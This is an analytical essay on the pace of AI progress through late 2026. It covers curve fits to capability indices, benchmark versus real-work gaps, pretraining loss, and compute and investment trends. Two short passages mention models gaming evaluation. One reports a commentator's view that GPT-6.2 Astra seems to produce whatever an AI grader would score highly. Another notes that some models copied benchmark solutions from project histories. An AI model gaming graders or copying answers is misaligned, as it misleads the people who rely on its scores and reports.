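That first analysis compared only a single line with two joined lines, so it left open whether progress had changed pace once or had been speeding up all along. In April 2026 Epoch AI published a broader test comparing eight curves on four measures of ability.

Two of the measures were the ECI and the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. For the third, Epoch combined several mathematics benchmarks, this time applying item response theory to individual questions. The fourth came from WeirdML V2, in which models write machine-learning code with only five attempts and no outside tools.

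In the formulas below, *y* is the measure, *t* is time in years and the other letters are numbers that the fit chooses.

| Curve | Formula | What happens to the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | $a + bt$ | Stays the same |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Can jump once and change once |
| Broken line | One line, or two with a break between them | Changes at most once |
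| Log-augmented line | $a + t(b + c\ln t)$ | Rises, more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | $a + bt + ct^2$ | Rises by a fixed amount each year |
| Power law | $a + b(t+t_0)^p$, with $p>1$ | Rises in a way that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | $a + be^{ct}$ | Rises by a fixed percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | $a + b/(t_0 - t)$ | Becomes infinite at time $t_0$ |

The time horizon was already on a logarithmic scale, so the single line represents steady exponential growth, and the exponential curve represents much faster growth.

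Because a flexible curve can always closely match the data it is fitted to, Epoch tested each curve on data left out of the fitting. For the ECI, it first fitted all eight curves to models released up to June 2024 and measured how far each curve's predictions were from the later scores. It then repeated the procedure, adding one model at a time to the fitting data. Epoch had decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the six months after each cutoff. It also repeated the test with the data prepared in four ways. One of these filled in daily values between releases, because otherwise a year with many releases can look like a year of fast progress.

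On three of the four measures, progress since 2023 clearly sped up rather than following a single straight line. Across those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models fit the data best. They showed a one-off jump when reasoning models arrived, and the line for reasoning models was then two to three times as steep as the line for other models.

WeirdML showed no speed-up, and a single line fitted its scores best. Epoch suggests this is because developers had not aimed their recent reinforcement learning at tasks that allow so few attempts and no tools. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so the analysis might have missed a real change.

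The three measures that showed acceleration, out of four, overlap, so they are weaker evidence than three independent results would be. Both the ECI and the mathematics index include FrontierMath and the mock competition. All three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers and developers have worked hardest, and Epoch warns that progress on other kinds of task may not have accelerated as much. The winning curve also benefited somewhat from hindsight, because nobody in June 2024 could have known to draw a separate line for reasoning models, while fitting a quadratic doesn't require that knowledge.

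### One jump or continuing acceleration

Epoch tested how stable the ranking was by leaving out single models or short stretches of data. On each measure, several other upward-bending curves did about as well as the best one, so Epoch could not identify a single growth law.

A made-up example shows why steady growth and acceleration are hard to tell apart over a short period. Two curves each gain 24.5 points between September 2024 and June 2026, close to what the record gained. The first rises by a steady 14 points a year. The second starts at 10.5 points a year, and that pace increases by 4 points each year. Over those 21 months the curves are never more than about 1.5 points apart, while the 90% interval for a single leading model is typically 2 or 3 points on either side, so curve fitting can't reliably distinguish them. If both continued, they would be 32 points apart by September 2029.

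If progress jumped once and then followed a steeper line, the pace multiplier rose to about 2 and has stayed there. A decade of progress at the old rate, 80 points, would then take nearly six years at 14 points a year, whether the count starts in 2026 or 2030. In September 2024, the first reasoning models beat the previous record by 6.6 points. Gaining 80 points in one year would require about ten more jumps of that size on top of the usual 14 points.

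Continuing acceleration would eventually bring a tenfold pace without any more jumps, but the timing depends on the shape of the acceleration. The second curve in the example would not reach 80 points a year until 2042. An exponential curve could reach that pace much sooner, and a hyperbolic one would pass it, and every other pace, by a fixed date. Showing that progress is accelerating is therefore not enough to tell whether a tenfold pace is a few years away or a generation.

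In a round-up of its 2025 work, Epoch AI noted that laboratories did not expect to keep expanding reinforcement learning so quickly for more than a year or two, and that exceptional growth could soon slow. *METR Time Horizons* also forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. The index showed no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. Its record rose about 12 points in the year to December 2025 and about 19 in the next eleven months.

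Much of the latest gain comes from one model. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released on 9 November, scored 174, five points more than Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The trend of 14 points a year would have reached about 168 by that date, so Fable 5.2 was roughly five months ahead of it. The record had risen 11.5 points in the five months since Fable 5 in June, or 28 points a year.

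A similar jump happened in 2024, when the record rose by 12.7 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and OpenAI's o1 in December, an annual rate of about 25 points. That pace did not last, and the record rose only another 12 points over the next twelve months. Fable 5.2 could be a second such jump or the start of faster growth, and Bogaart and colleagues rightly call it just one data point.

The score itself can also change. Astra's rose from 166 to 169 between Lee's analysis and November. Every new result can shift the whole scale slightly, and Epoch had also just changed its method. Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, introduced a version that gives better-founded margins of error and the probability that one model is better than another. It moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about one point on average. Two weeks later, Tim H (2026)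 pointed out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that the new scores depend on how perfect results are handled. In the logistic formula a perfect score implies infinite ability, so 100% has to be replaced with a slightly lower figure. The strongest models have the largest number of perfect scores, so the choice of figure probably affects them most.

Even at face value, 28 points a year is a little over three times the pace before April 2024, so a decade of progress at the old pace would take just under three years. The public index leaves out unreleased models, which Anthropic scores on its own version, the AECI.

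## Where test scores and real work part ways

METR's chart and the Epoch index both rely mainly on tasks that a computer can mark, and most paid work is harder to mark. Lee points out that workplace tasks often depend on other tasks and other people, that it may be unclear what needs doing, and that colleagues can disagree about whether a finished job is any good. In a passage that Witkin quotes, METR describes similar limits in its own tasks, which involve no other agents to coordinate or compete with, and few of which require careful use of a limited resource. If models are improving more slowly on messier work, the doubling of the pace since 2024 partly reflects the kinds of tasks being tested.

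### Developers with and without AI

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a randomised trial that METR published in 2025, gave an early sign of a gap between test scores and real work. Tasks were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI, so a difference in speed was probably due to the AI. The models of early 2025 made the experienced developers in the trial slower. Yet in April of that year, o3 reached a time horizon of nearly two hours on METR's tests.

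That finding is now out of date. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a follow-up study in which newer models sped developers up. Some developers declined to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to speed that work up, so METR thinks the true effect was larger than the raw data suggest.

Many developers also run several agents (models that write and run code on their own) at once, which makes any measure based on time per task misleading. A developer might finish a task in one hour when working on one at a time, and four tasks in two hours when working on all four at once. Each task then takes twice as long, but output per hour doubles. METR now considers the trial design unreliable and is looking at alternatives, including automated analysis of the records agents leave.

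### OpenAI's agents at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) analyses such records from the company's own research organisation. The company grouped the tasks that staff had given to coding agents by how long each would probably take a person, and used an AI classifier to judge whether the agent had succeeded. The company left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain and any data point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

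Even this record of real work probably favours tasks with clear, verifiable results, because it leaves out uncertain outcomes. The September figures also include successes that needed human help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

A November update from OpenAI, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, gives success rates for agents working on their own. Between March and October 2026, the estimated rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

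The rates differ widely between kinds of work. The table combines OpenAI's summary with figures from TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). The iXBT figures cover technical questions and training environments. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

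| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluating models | 29% |
| Writing code for running and serving models | 25% |

Models do especially well on programming benchmarks, but programming ranks near the bottom here. One likely reason is that code for serving models has to fit into a large existing system, while a benchmark problem is self-contained. Task length may also matter, if monitoring jobs tend to be short.

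The spread also makes the overall trend harder to interpret. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in what researchers delegate. In January, agents mostly wrote research and infrastructure code. By August, staff were also using them much more for technical help and monitoring runs, the two kinds of work with the highest success rates.

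Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 30% of everything else. If monitoring grows from 10% to 30% of the work, the overall success rate rises from 35% to 45% without any improvement in the model. That shift would explain less than half of the 23-point rise OpenAI measured. But researchers have also been handing over higher-level tasks as the agents improve, which makes the mix of tasks harder and hides some of the progress.

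### Nine minutes at Google, sixteen at OpenAI

Google has released less, publishing a similar chart for a single period with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* gives 13 October 2026 as the date of the last update to the model's documentation. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* makes the sharpest criticism of the benchmark trend so far, based on both companies' figures.

Naam looks at the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time. Inside Google that is about nine minutes, and inside OpenAI about 16, after an upward adjustment. Estimates that convert ECI scores into time horizons come out 41 times longer than Google's figure and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, or roughly six and nine hours. Naam adds that the gap is growing every month. (Anthropic, which has the highest-scoring public model, has not released comparable data, and Naam calls that irresponsible.)

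Part of the gap comes from measuring different people's working time. METR's task lengths are based on how long a capable outsider takes, and Naam accepts that an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. Dividing by ten leaves a gap of three or four times. Dividing instead by 5 to 18, the range from METR's trial on its own code, would leave a gap of about two to eight times. Both corrections assume that OpenAI and Google estimated the time an insider would need. If their estimates are closer to a newcomer's time, the correction should be smaller.

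The benchmark side of the comparison is also shaky, because the nine-hour figure is an extrapolation. The Mythos Preview's 80% horizon of about four hours is based on tasks METR actually ran, and using it lowers the ratio to OpenAI's figure from 33 to 15.

Some tasks are impossible for any agent because the request is ambiguous or a tool is broken. Such tasks lower the 80% horizon far more than the 50% horizon. Suppose one task in ten fails for these reasons. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent must then succeed at 89% of the rest. If the success curve is as flat as OpenAI's October figures imply, that cuts the 80% horizon by about two-thirds and the 50% horizon by less than a third. If one task in five failed this way, an agent could reach 80% only by completing all the others. Naam's adjustment to OpenAI's data is meant to allow for this, and he reports that the uncertainty about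 it hardly affects the conclusions.

Some benchmark tasks are also broken. SWE-Bench Pro is a set of programming problems drawn from the histories of real software projects. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that OpenAI then reviewed the benchmark. AI agents and a human researcher found 200 flawed tasks, and five experienced developers counted 249. In one task, the instructions specified a single space, but a hidden test required two.

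The best models scored 80%, although the maximum would have been 73% if every flawed task were impossible. Some flawed tests were too lenient and passed incomplete work, and some models had copied the solution from the project's history. Bad tasks can therefore push a score up or down, and a benchmark made from real work isn't automatically a better guide to real work.

Together, these corrections could plausibly shrink Naam's gap from more than thirtyfold to between twofold and tenfold, but I don't expect them to close it. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI itself reported that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original suite.

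### Does a lower level mean slower growth?

If the gap between test scores and real work stays at a factor of 33, real work is improving as fast as the scores, only with a delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if the horizon doubles every four months, the delay is about 20 months. Naam's case against rapid progress therefore depends on the gap getting wider. Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than an extension of METR's trend would predict.

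OpenAI's published rates allow a rough check, which involves drawing METR's success curve through each month's two points. The two-to-four-hour tasks are treated as lasting 2.8 hours and the four-to-eight-hour tasks as lasting 5.7 hours, the geometric midpoints of those ranges.

| OpenAI's internal tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
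| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

iXBT reports that OpenAI's frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on the company's internal version of the ECI. At five points per doubling, the horizon should double every 3.7 months. Naam is therefore right that the gap widened on this data, by a factor of about three at 80% success but only about 1.4 at 50%.

The 80% row is sensitive to small changes in the data, because it extends the curve a long way from tasks on which agents succeeded less than half the time. If October's success rate on the longest tasks had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes and its doubling time under eight months, while the 50% horizon would hardly change. Naam had more of OpenAI's data, so the slow growth at 80% may well be real. But it was measured over only a few months, during which the mix of tasks was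 changing.

Progress can be measured without fitting a curve. In October, agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks (35%) than they had in March on tasks half as long (23%). At that modest level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. That is at least as fast as METR's long-run trend, though nobody has data on real work from before 2026 to show whether progress on such work has sped up.

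The slow growth at high reliability would matter a good deal if it lasted. On METR's own tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at almost the same rate. But at OpenAI, agents got much better at sometimes finishing long jobs and only slightly better at dependably finishing short ones. That kind of progress helps a lot when someone can check the result and try again, but much less when they want to hand over the work without checking it.

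### Work without an answer key

Reinforcement learning needs a score, which is easy to provide for a proof or a program but hard for a decision about what to research next. So better results on verifiable tasks might not carry over to judgement. Kinniment and colleagues tested this in METR's November update, using tasks relevant to automating AI research.

In one task, models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers graded the designs. They considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of the results. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

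Models are nonetheless improving at this work. METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Evidently a design can clear METR's bar and still not be worth using. Two grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a growth rate, however, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. METR's graders also specialize in designing evaluations, so their standard is stricter than most workplaces would apply.

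Having known answers to check against makes the clearest difference in scientific software. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* describes a field report by OpenAI and academic partners on eight projects, mostly in biology. In one, the team used agents to rebuild STAR, a program of more than 20,000 lines that works out where in a genome a fragment of genetic material came from. To check the rebuild, the team ran the original and the new version on 10,000 short fragments from yeast, and the results matched more than 99.8% of the time. Another project combined 15 quality-control tools into one program and cut the running time from 15.5 hours to 15 minutes.

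Both projects had older software to compare against. Across the eight projects, agents finished well-defined tasks quickly but could not reliably judge whether the result was scientifically correct, so researchers spent less of their time writing code and more of it checking results. OpenAI's staff describe something similar. Infobae reports complaints that agents lack research taste and produce "AI slop" that needs close review, and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

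Models may still fail at a task that is scored automatically if improving the score takes new ideas. METR tested six models on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR started the models from an already highly optimised version, gave each up to $10,000 per run, and compared their gains with people's, which take very roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1% improvement.

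GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made about 1% and 1.5%, respectively. METR estimated that the models were better value than people only for budgets below a limit that ranged from nothing to $3,300, depending on the model. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the models' ideas could in principle be added to the project, though many were not very original. Stronger models have appeared since, so the dollar figures are probably out of date.

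Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. It also seems very good at producing whatever an AI grader would mark highly. This is one commentator's reading of mostly negative user feedback, not a measurement, but it fits what one would expect if training rewards the score more than what the score is meant to measure.

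### Learning on the job

Epoch AI built EBR-bench to test whether models, like people, get better at a task with practice. In it, a model repeatedly plays a complex board game, Earthborne Rangers. Bogaart and colleagues reported in July 2026 that there was little evidence that models learned from experience. The issue containing their report also describes MirrorCode, in which models work alone, sometimes for weeks at a time, to rebuild existing programs, some tens of thousands of lines long. The best model scored 56%. So by mid-2026 models could make substantial progress on very large, exactly specified projects, even though they showed little sign of improving at a board game with practice.

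This weakness matters when comparing outsiders with insiders. A new employee who takes ten hours over a task in the first week may need only one a year later, after learning the code, the tools and what colleagues want. A model that doesn't learn from its attempts has to get that context from instructions or notes each time. One board game is weak evidence for such a general limit, and Epoch plans to keep using the test to check whether newer models overcome it.

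## The inputs behind the gains: compute, algorithms and money

Since 2024, AI has improved about twice as fast as before, at least on tasks that a computer can score. Developers achieved this with more chips, better methods and a great deal of money, and the pace will last only if some of these inputs keep growing quickly.

### Compute times efficiency

Effective compute is the product of the first two:

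$$E = C \times A$$

*C* is training compute, counted in operations (single calculations), and *A* is algorithmic efficiency, set at 1 in some starting year. Suppose a developer uses four times as much compute as last year, and better methods get three times as much out of each operation. Effective compute then grows twelvefold, so the new model should be about as good as one trained with last year's methods on twelve times last year's compute.

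Growth in compute and growth in efficiency multiply, so each one's share of the combined growth can be measured in doublings. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, compute grows 4.5-fold a year and efficiency threefold, so efficiency accounts for 42% of the doublings. If efficiency grows sixfold instead, it accounts for 54%.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* counts anything that reduces the training compute needed for a given level of ability as an efficiency gain. This includes better data, and the article calls the usual term, "algorithmic progress", a bit of a misnomer.

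### How fast efficiency is growing

Ho and colleagues estimated the sixfold figure in their December 2025 paper on the method behind the ECI. They compared models' capability scores with estimates of their training compute, to see how much less compute later models needed for the same score. If a model needed 6 × 10²⁴ operations one year, an equally good one would need about 10²⁴ the next.

The answer depends heavily on which models are included. The post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gave a figure ten times as high. A commenter objected that most of this came from a few models, such as Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and xAI's Grok 3, whose developers probably used enormous amounts of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If the first model to reach some level was trained with ten times the compute it needed, the next one can look ten times as efficient without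 any new invention. The commenter expected that leaving those models out would give a result close to earlier estimates. The lower figures are therefore easier to defend, but the disagreement shows that a single number like "sixfold" is weak evidence on its own.

All such estimates also depend on how much compute each model took to train, which developers rarely disclose. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and some took far fewer, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. His statement gave outsiders a reason to doubt their guesses about training compute.

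Outside estimates put GPT-4's training, completed by early 2023, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Three years of growth at 4.5-fold a year would bring that to 1.8 × 10²⁷. Some of Anthropic's best models therefore used about a twentieth of what the trend implied, or less. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview, had guessed 10²⁷ operations for that model. McCandlish said only "most", so Mythos may be an exception. But if outsiders overestimate a model's compute tenfold, they underestimate its efficiency by the same factor. Correcting an error of that size over three years would raise an estimated yearly efficiency gain from sixfold to thirteenfold.

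On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded to a proposal from OpenAI in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), writing that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth in ability in recent years. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single training run exceeding 10²⁶ operations. But he also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because laboratories need it for experiments, synthetic training data and reinforcement learning. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 gives the fullest figures from the exchange in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

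The final training run can be a small part of the cost of developing a leading model. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip and $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations costs roughly $140 million. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* puts the cost of developing a leading model in the billions of dollars. Developers presumably spend much of the difference working out what to put in the run. So even when a model improves through better algorithms, the developer may have spent a lot on compute to find them.

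### Why the two don't separate cleanly

Researchers measure a single algorithmic improvement by its compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more compute a developer would need to get the same result without it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes an experiment that measured this gain for several improvements, using a version of GPT-2 about a tenth of the original size. Some improvements, such as layer normalization, help models of every size, while others help much more in large training runs.

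The Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is the most important case. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports experiments comparing it with the LSTM, the design it replaced. Matching the Transformer with an LSTM took about six times as much compute at a scale of 10¹⁵ operations and 28 times as much at 10¹⁷, so the advantage roughly doubled with each tenfold increase in compute. The researchers extrapolated to an advantage of 91 times at the scale of the first Transformers in 2017.

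In the formula above, *A* then depends partly on *C*. If compute had stopped growing in 2017, the Transformer would have looked like a smaller advance, and estimates of algorithmic progress since then would be lower. For the same reason, if a developer's compute stops growing, its efficiency gains will probably shrink.

How much the gains shrink depends on how they are measured. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, argues that companies probably measure their gains every few months, at about the scale they are using. Compute grows little in that time, so little of the measured gain comes from growth in scale. Comparing this year's methods with those of a decade ago, at today's scale, would inflate the figure much more. Davidson is guessing at company practice, though, and asks the companies to publish the data.

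### Pretraining loss

A more direct way to follow one part of the process is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. For a text of *N* tokens (words or fragments of words), it is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p(x_i \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{i-1})$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. The same quantity goes by the name of log-perplexity.

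In November 2026 OpenAI published the loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on part of its own code that it keeps out of training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, puts GPT-3.5 at about 0.99 and GPT-4 at about 0.91 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. The Chinese technology site 机器之心 gives 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.732 for an unreleased model. A loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.761 means 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, that difference makes the correct text billions of times more probable.

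Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two lines to the OpenAI data. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the new rate, loss would fall in 17 months by as much as it would have in a decade at the old rate (0.22). No other measure discussed so far comes as close to a decade's progress in a year.

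But the baseline is unusually slow. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. GPT-4.5, a larger model, was an exception. The earlier step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.08 in about a year or less, and the 2026 decline is at most twice as fast as that.

OpenAI's earlier trouble with pretraining could explain much of the jump. In the LessWrong post *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that the company failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then applied two years of accumulated research at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model from around March 2026 in similar terms, and the kink in the data falls at about that time. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and in smaller part to automation.

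Anthropic's curve also suggests that OpenAI was catching up in 2026. Faisal (2026) explains in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that the companies use different data and units, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Between mid-2024 and November 2026, the loss of Anthropic's released models fell from 0.279 to 0.237, or 15%. OpenAI's fell from 0.904 to 0.761, or 16%, but most of that drop came in 2026.

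机器之心 describes Anthropic's loss curve as turning sharply downwards in 2026, but this is hard to see in the released models. Their loss fell by about 0.018 a year from Claude 1 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and by 0.024 a year from then to Fable 5.2. However, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached the same loss as 3.7 eight months earlier, and if the first period ends there instead, the decline is slower in the second period than in the first. Three internal models show a steeper fall, from 0.238 in August 2026 to 0.225 in November, but three points over three months are too few to establish a trend.

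Some of the shape may come from how progress was measured. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that OpenAI's GPT-4o splits text into tokens differently from GPT-4. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so failing to correct for the change could have hidden some progress in 2024, but it would not explain the drop in 2026.

Equal falls in loss do not mean equal progress either. Text contains some randomness that no model can predict, so loss has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.5, going from 0.9 to 0.8 would remove a quarter of the avoidable loss, and going from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove a third of what remained. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring large gains in ability.

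### Equal loss, unequal ability

Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning at all, which Kaplan raises as an objection to Pachocki's suggestion that laboratories use loss to set shared limits on development. The omission also makes loss useful for identifying gains made after pretraining, since these must explain any difference in ability between two models with the same loss. The figures below are from 机器之心 and measure ability on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch index.

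| Model | Pretraining loss (company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
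| Anthropic internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

OpenAI's o3 scored 22 points higher than GPT-4o, with almost no change in pretraining loss. A gain of that size would have taken nearly three years at the pace seen on the public index before April 2024, about 8 points a year. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower pretraining loss than either model but, without o3's additional training, scored 12 points below o3.

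Training accounts for only part of the 22-point gain. Reasoning models also use more compute on each answer, which adds to the cost of every question. Epoch AI notes that longer reasoning, heavier reinforcement learning and more compute per answer all arrived within a few months of each other, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The table also shows that loss doesn't convert into ability at a fixed rate. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a fall of 0.028 in loss went with a gain of 10 points. At that rate the fall from o3 to GPT-6.2 Astra would have been worth 50 points, but the gain was 27. (Anthropic tested OpenAI's models in their public settings and its own in the best internal ones, so comparisons within one company are safer.)

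METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models may differ in how well they use additional output, so a model that is much better at predicting the next token might not benefit equally from long reasoning. This hypothesis comes from a research note that METR reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports. For now, the sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's loss is not evidence of a sevenfold speed-up in its models' capabilities.

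### Was reinforcement learning a one-off gain?

Many people expected the fast progress of 2024 and 2025 to fade. The first reasoning models used very little compute for reinforcement learning, so developers could increase it many times over while barely raising total compute. If pretraining takes 100 units of compute and reinforcement learning takes 1, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total only from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and any further increase in reinforcement learning adds substantially to the total.

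| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 101 | |
| 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

The first tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises total compute by 9%, and the third raises it by 450%. Once reinforcement learning takes about half the total, it can't grow much faster than the total does. If each tenfold increase adds a similar amount of ability, progress should speed up for a year or two and then return to something like its old pace, from a higher level.

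The slowdown had not appeared in the Epoch index by November 2026, but that doesn't refute the argument. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist looked at each company separately in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) and found that the 2024 speed-up was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's models sped up only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two, and then took the lead. On this reading, two companies each doubled their pace once, at different times, and Anthropic's speed-up could be the same gain from reinforcement learning arriving later. If so, it is a mistake to multiply the two doublings into a fourfold speed-up of the frontier.

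Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 10.5 points more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the same loss, so reinforcement learning was already helping Anthropic by February 2025. The argument therefore depends on Anthropic having begun to use it on a very large scale later, which outsiders can't confirm. If the argument is right, Anthropic's line should stay straight, without bending upwards again, and should eventually flatten unless something else takes over.

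The gains show little sign of running out yet. Fable 5.1 came out about two months after Fable 5 and scored 4.7 points higher, with almost the same pretraining loss. OpenAI has found a second source of growth by improving its pretraining again. A one-off gain from one method can end without slowing the frontier if another gain arrives in time, as has happened so far.

### How long the inputs can keep growing

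The industry started with a lot of resources it had not yet used. Second Thoughts points out that when ChatGPT appeared, factories were already making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to AI chips. Huge amounts of text were already digital. The world's supply of AI computing grew about a thousandfold between the start of 2022 and the spring of 2026, or roughly fivefold a year.

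The gain from converting factories can't be repeated. According to a November 2026 data insight listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold, so developers got about 1.8 times as much agent work from each unit of compute. The thousandfold and 2.6-fold figures may not cover exactly the same chips, but they suggest that hardware growth has already slowed.

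Slower hardware growth need not hurt progress much if efficiency really improves sixfold a year. Cutting compute growth from 4.5-fold to 2.6-fold a year would reduce the number of times effective compute doubles each year by only about a sixth. With no growth in compute, effective compute would still double slightly more than half as often as before. The actual slowdown would be at least this large in each case, since some efficiency improvements work only at larger scale and researchers need compute to find new ones.

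Money could run short before the other inputs do. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan up to about $740 billion of capital spending in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), compared with about $410 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, 2026). If their spending kept growing 1.8-fold a year, it would pass $4 trillion in 2029, more than a tenth of annual US GDP. Growth at this rate will therefore almost certainly end before 2030, whatever investors think of AI.

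The building boom could end much sooner. It has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, with more cash going out than coming in, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026). Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) reported that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in the year. Investors have also become nervous. The Nasdaq fell 5.5% on 5 November, and the chip makers in the PHLX index lost a quarter of their value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2026).

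Existing chips would keep running if share prices fell. Companies have also signed leases and ordered equipment years ahead, so a loss of confidence in late 2026 would probably not slow the growth of compute until 2027 or 2028. Developers could still afford training runs of the size that Anthropic describes. They would more likely cut experiments and the chips that serve customers, which would slow progress less visibly.

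Money alone can't buy a place at the frontier. According to Second Thoughts, three of the five companies that have been able to spend billions on leading models have little to show for it. Meta, for example, had not produced a leading general-purpose model by mid-2026.

Very large models run well only on systems that join many chips closely together. In *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, Nesov expects Nvidia's next major rack-scale system, Rubin Ultra NVL576, to roll out as slowly as earlier ones. It is announced for 2027, and he expects it to be partly installed in 2028 and mostly in place only in 2029. Google's own chips already allow Google and Anthropic to serve models of that size. OpenAI lacks comparable access to those chips and might have to wait until 2028 or 2029 to offer such models to all its users. The limit therefore affects individual companies more than the frontier as a whole.

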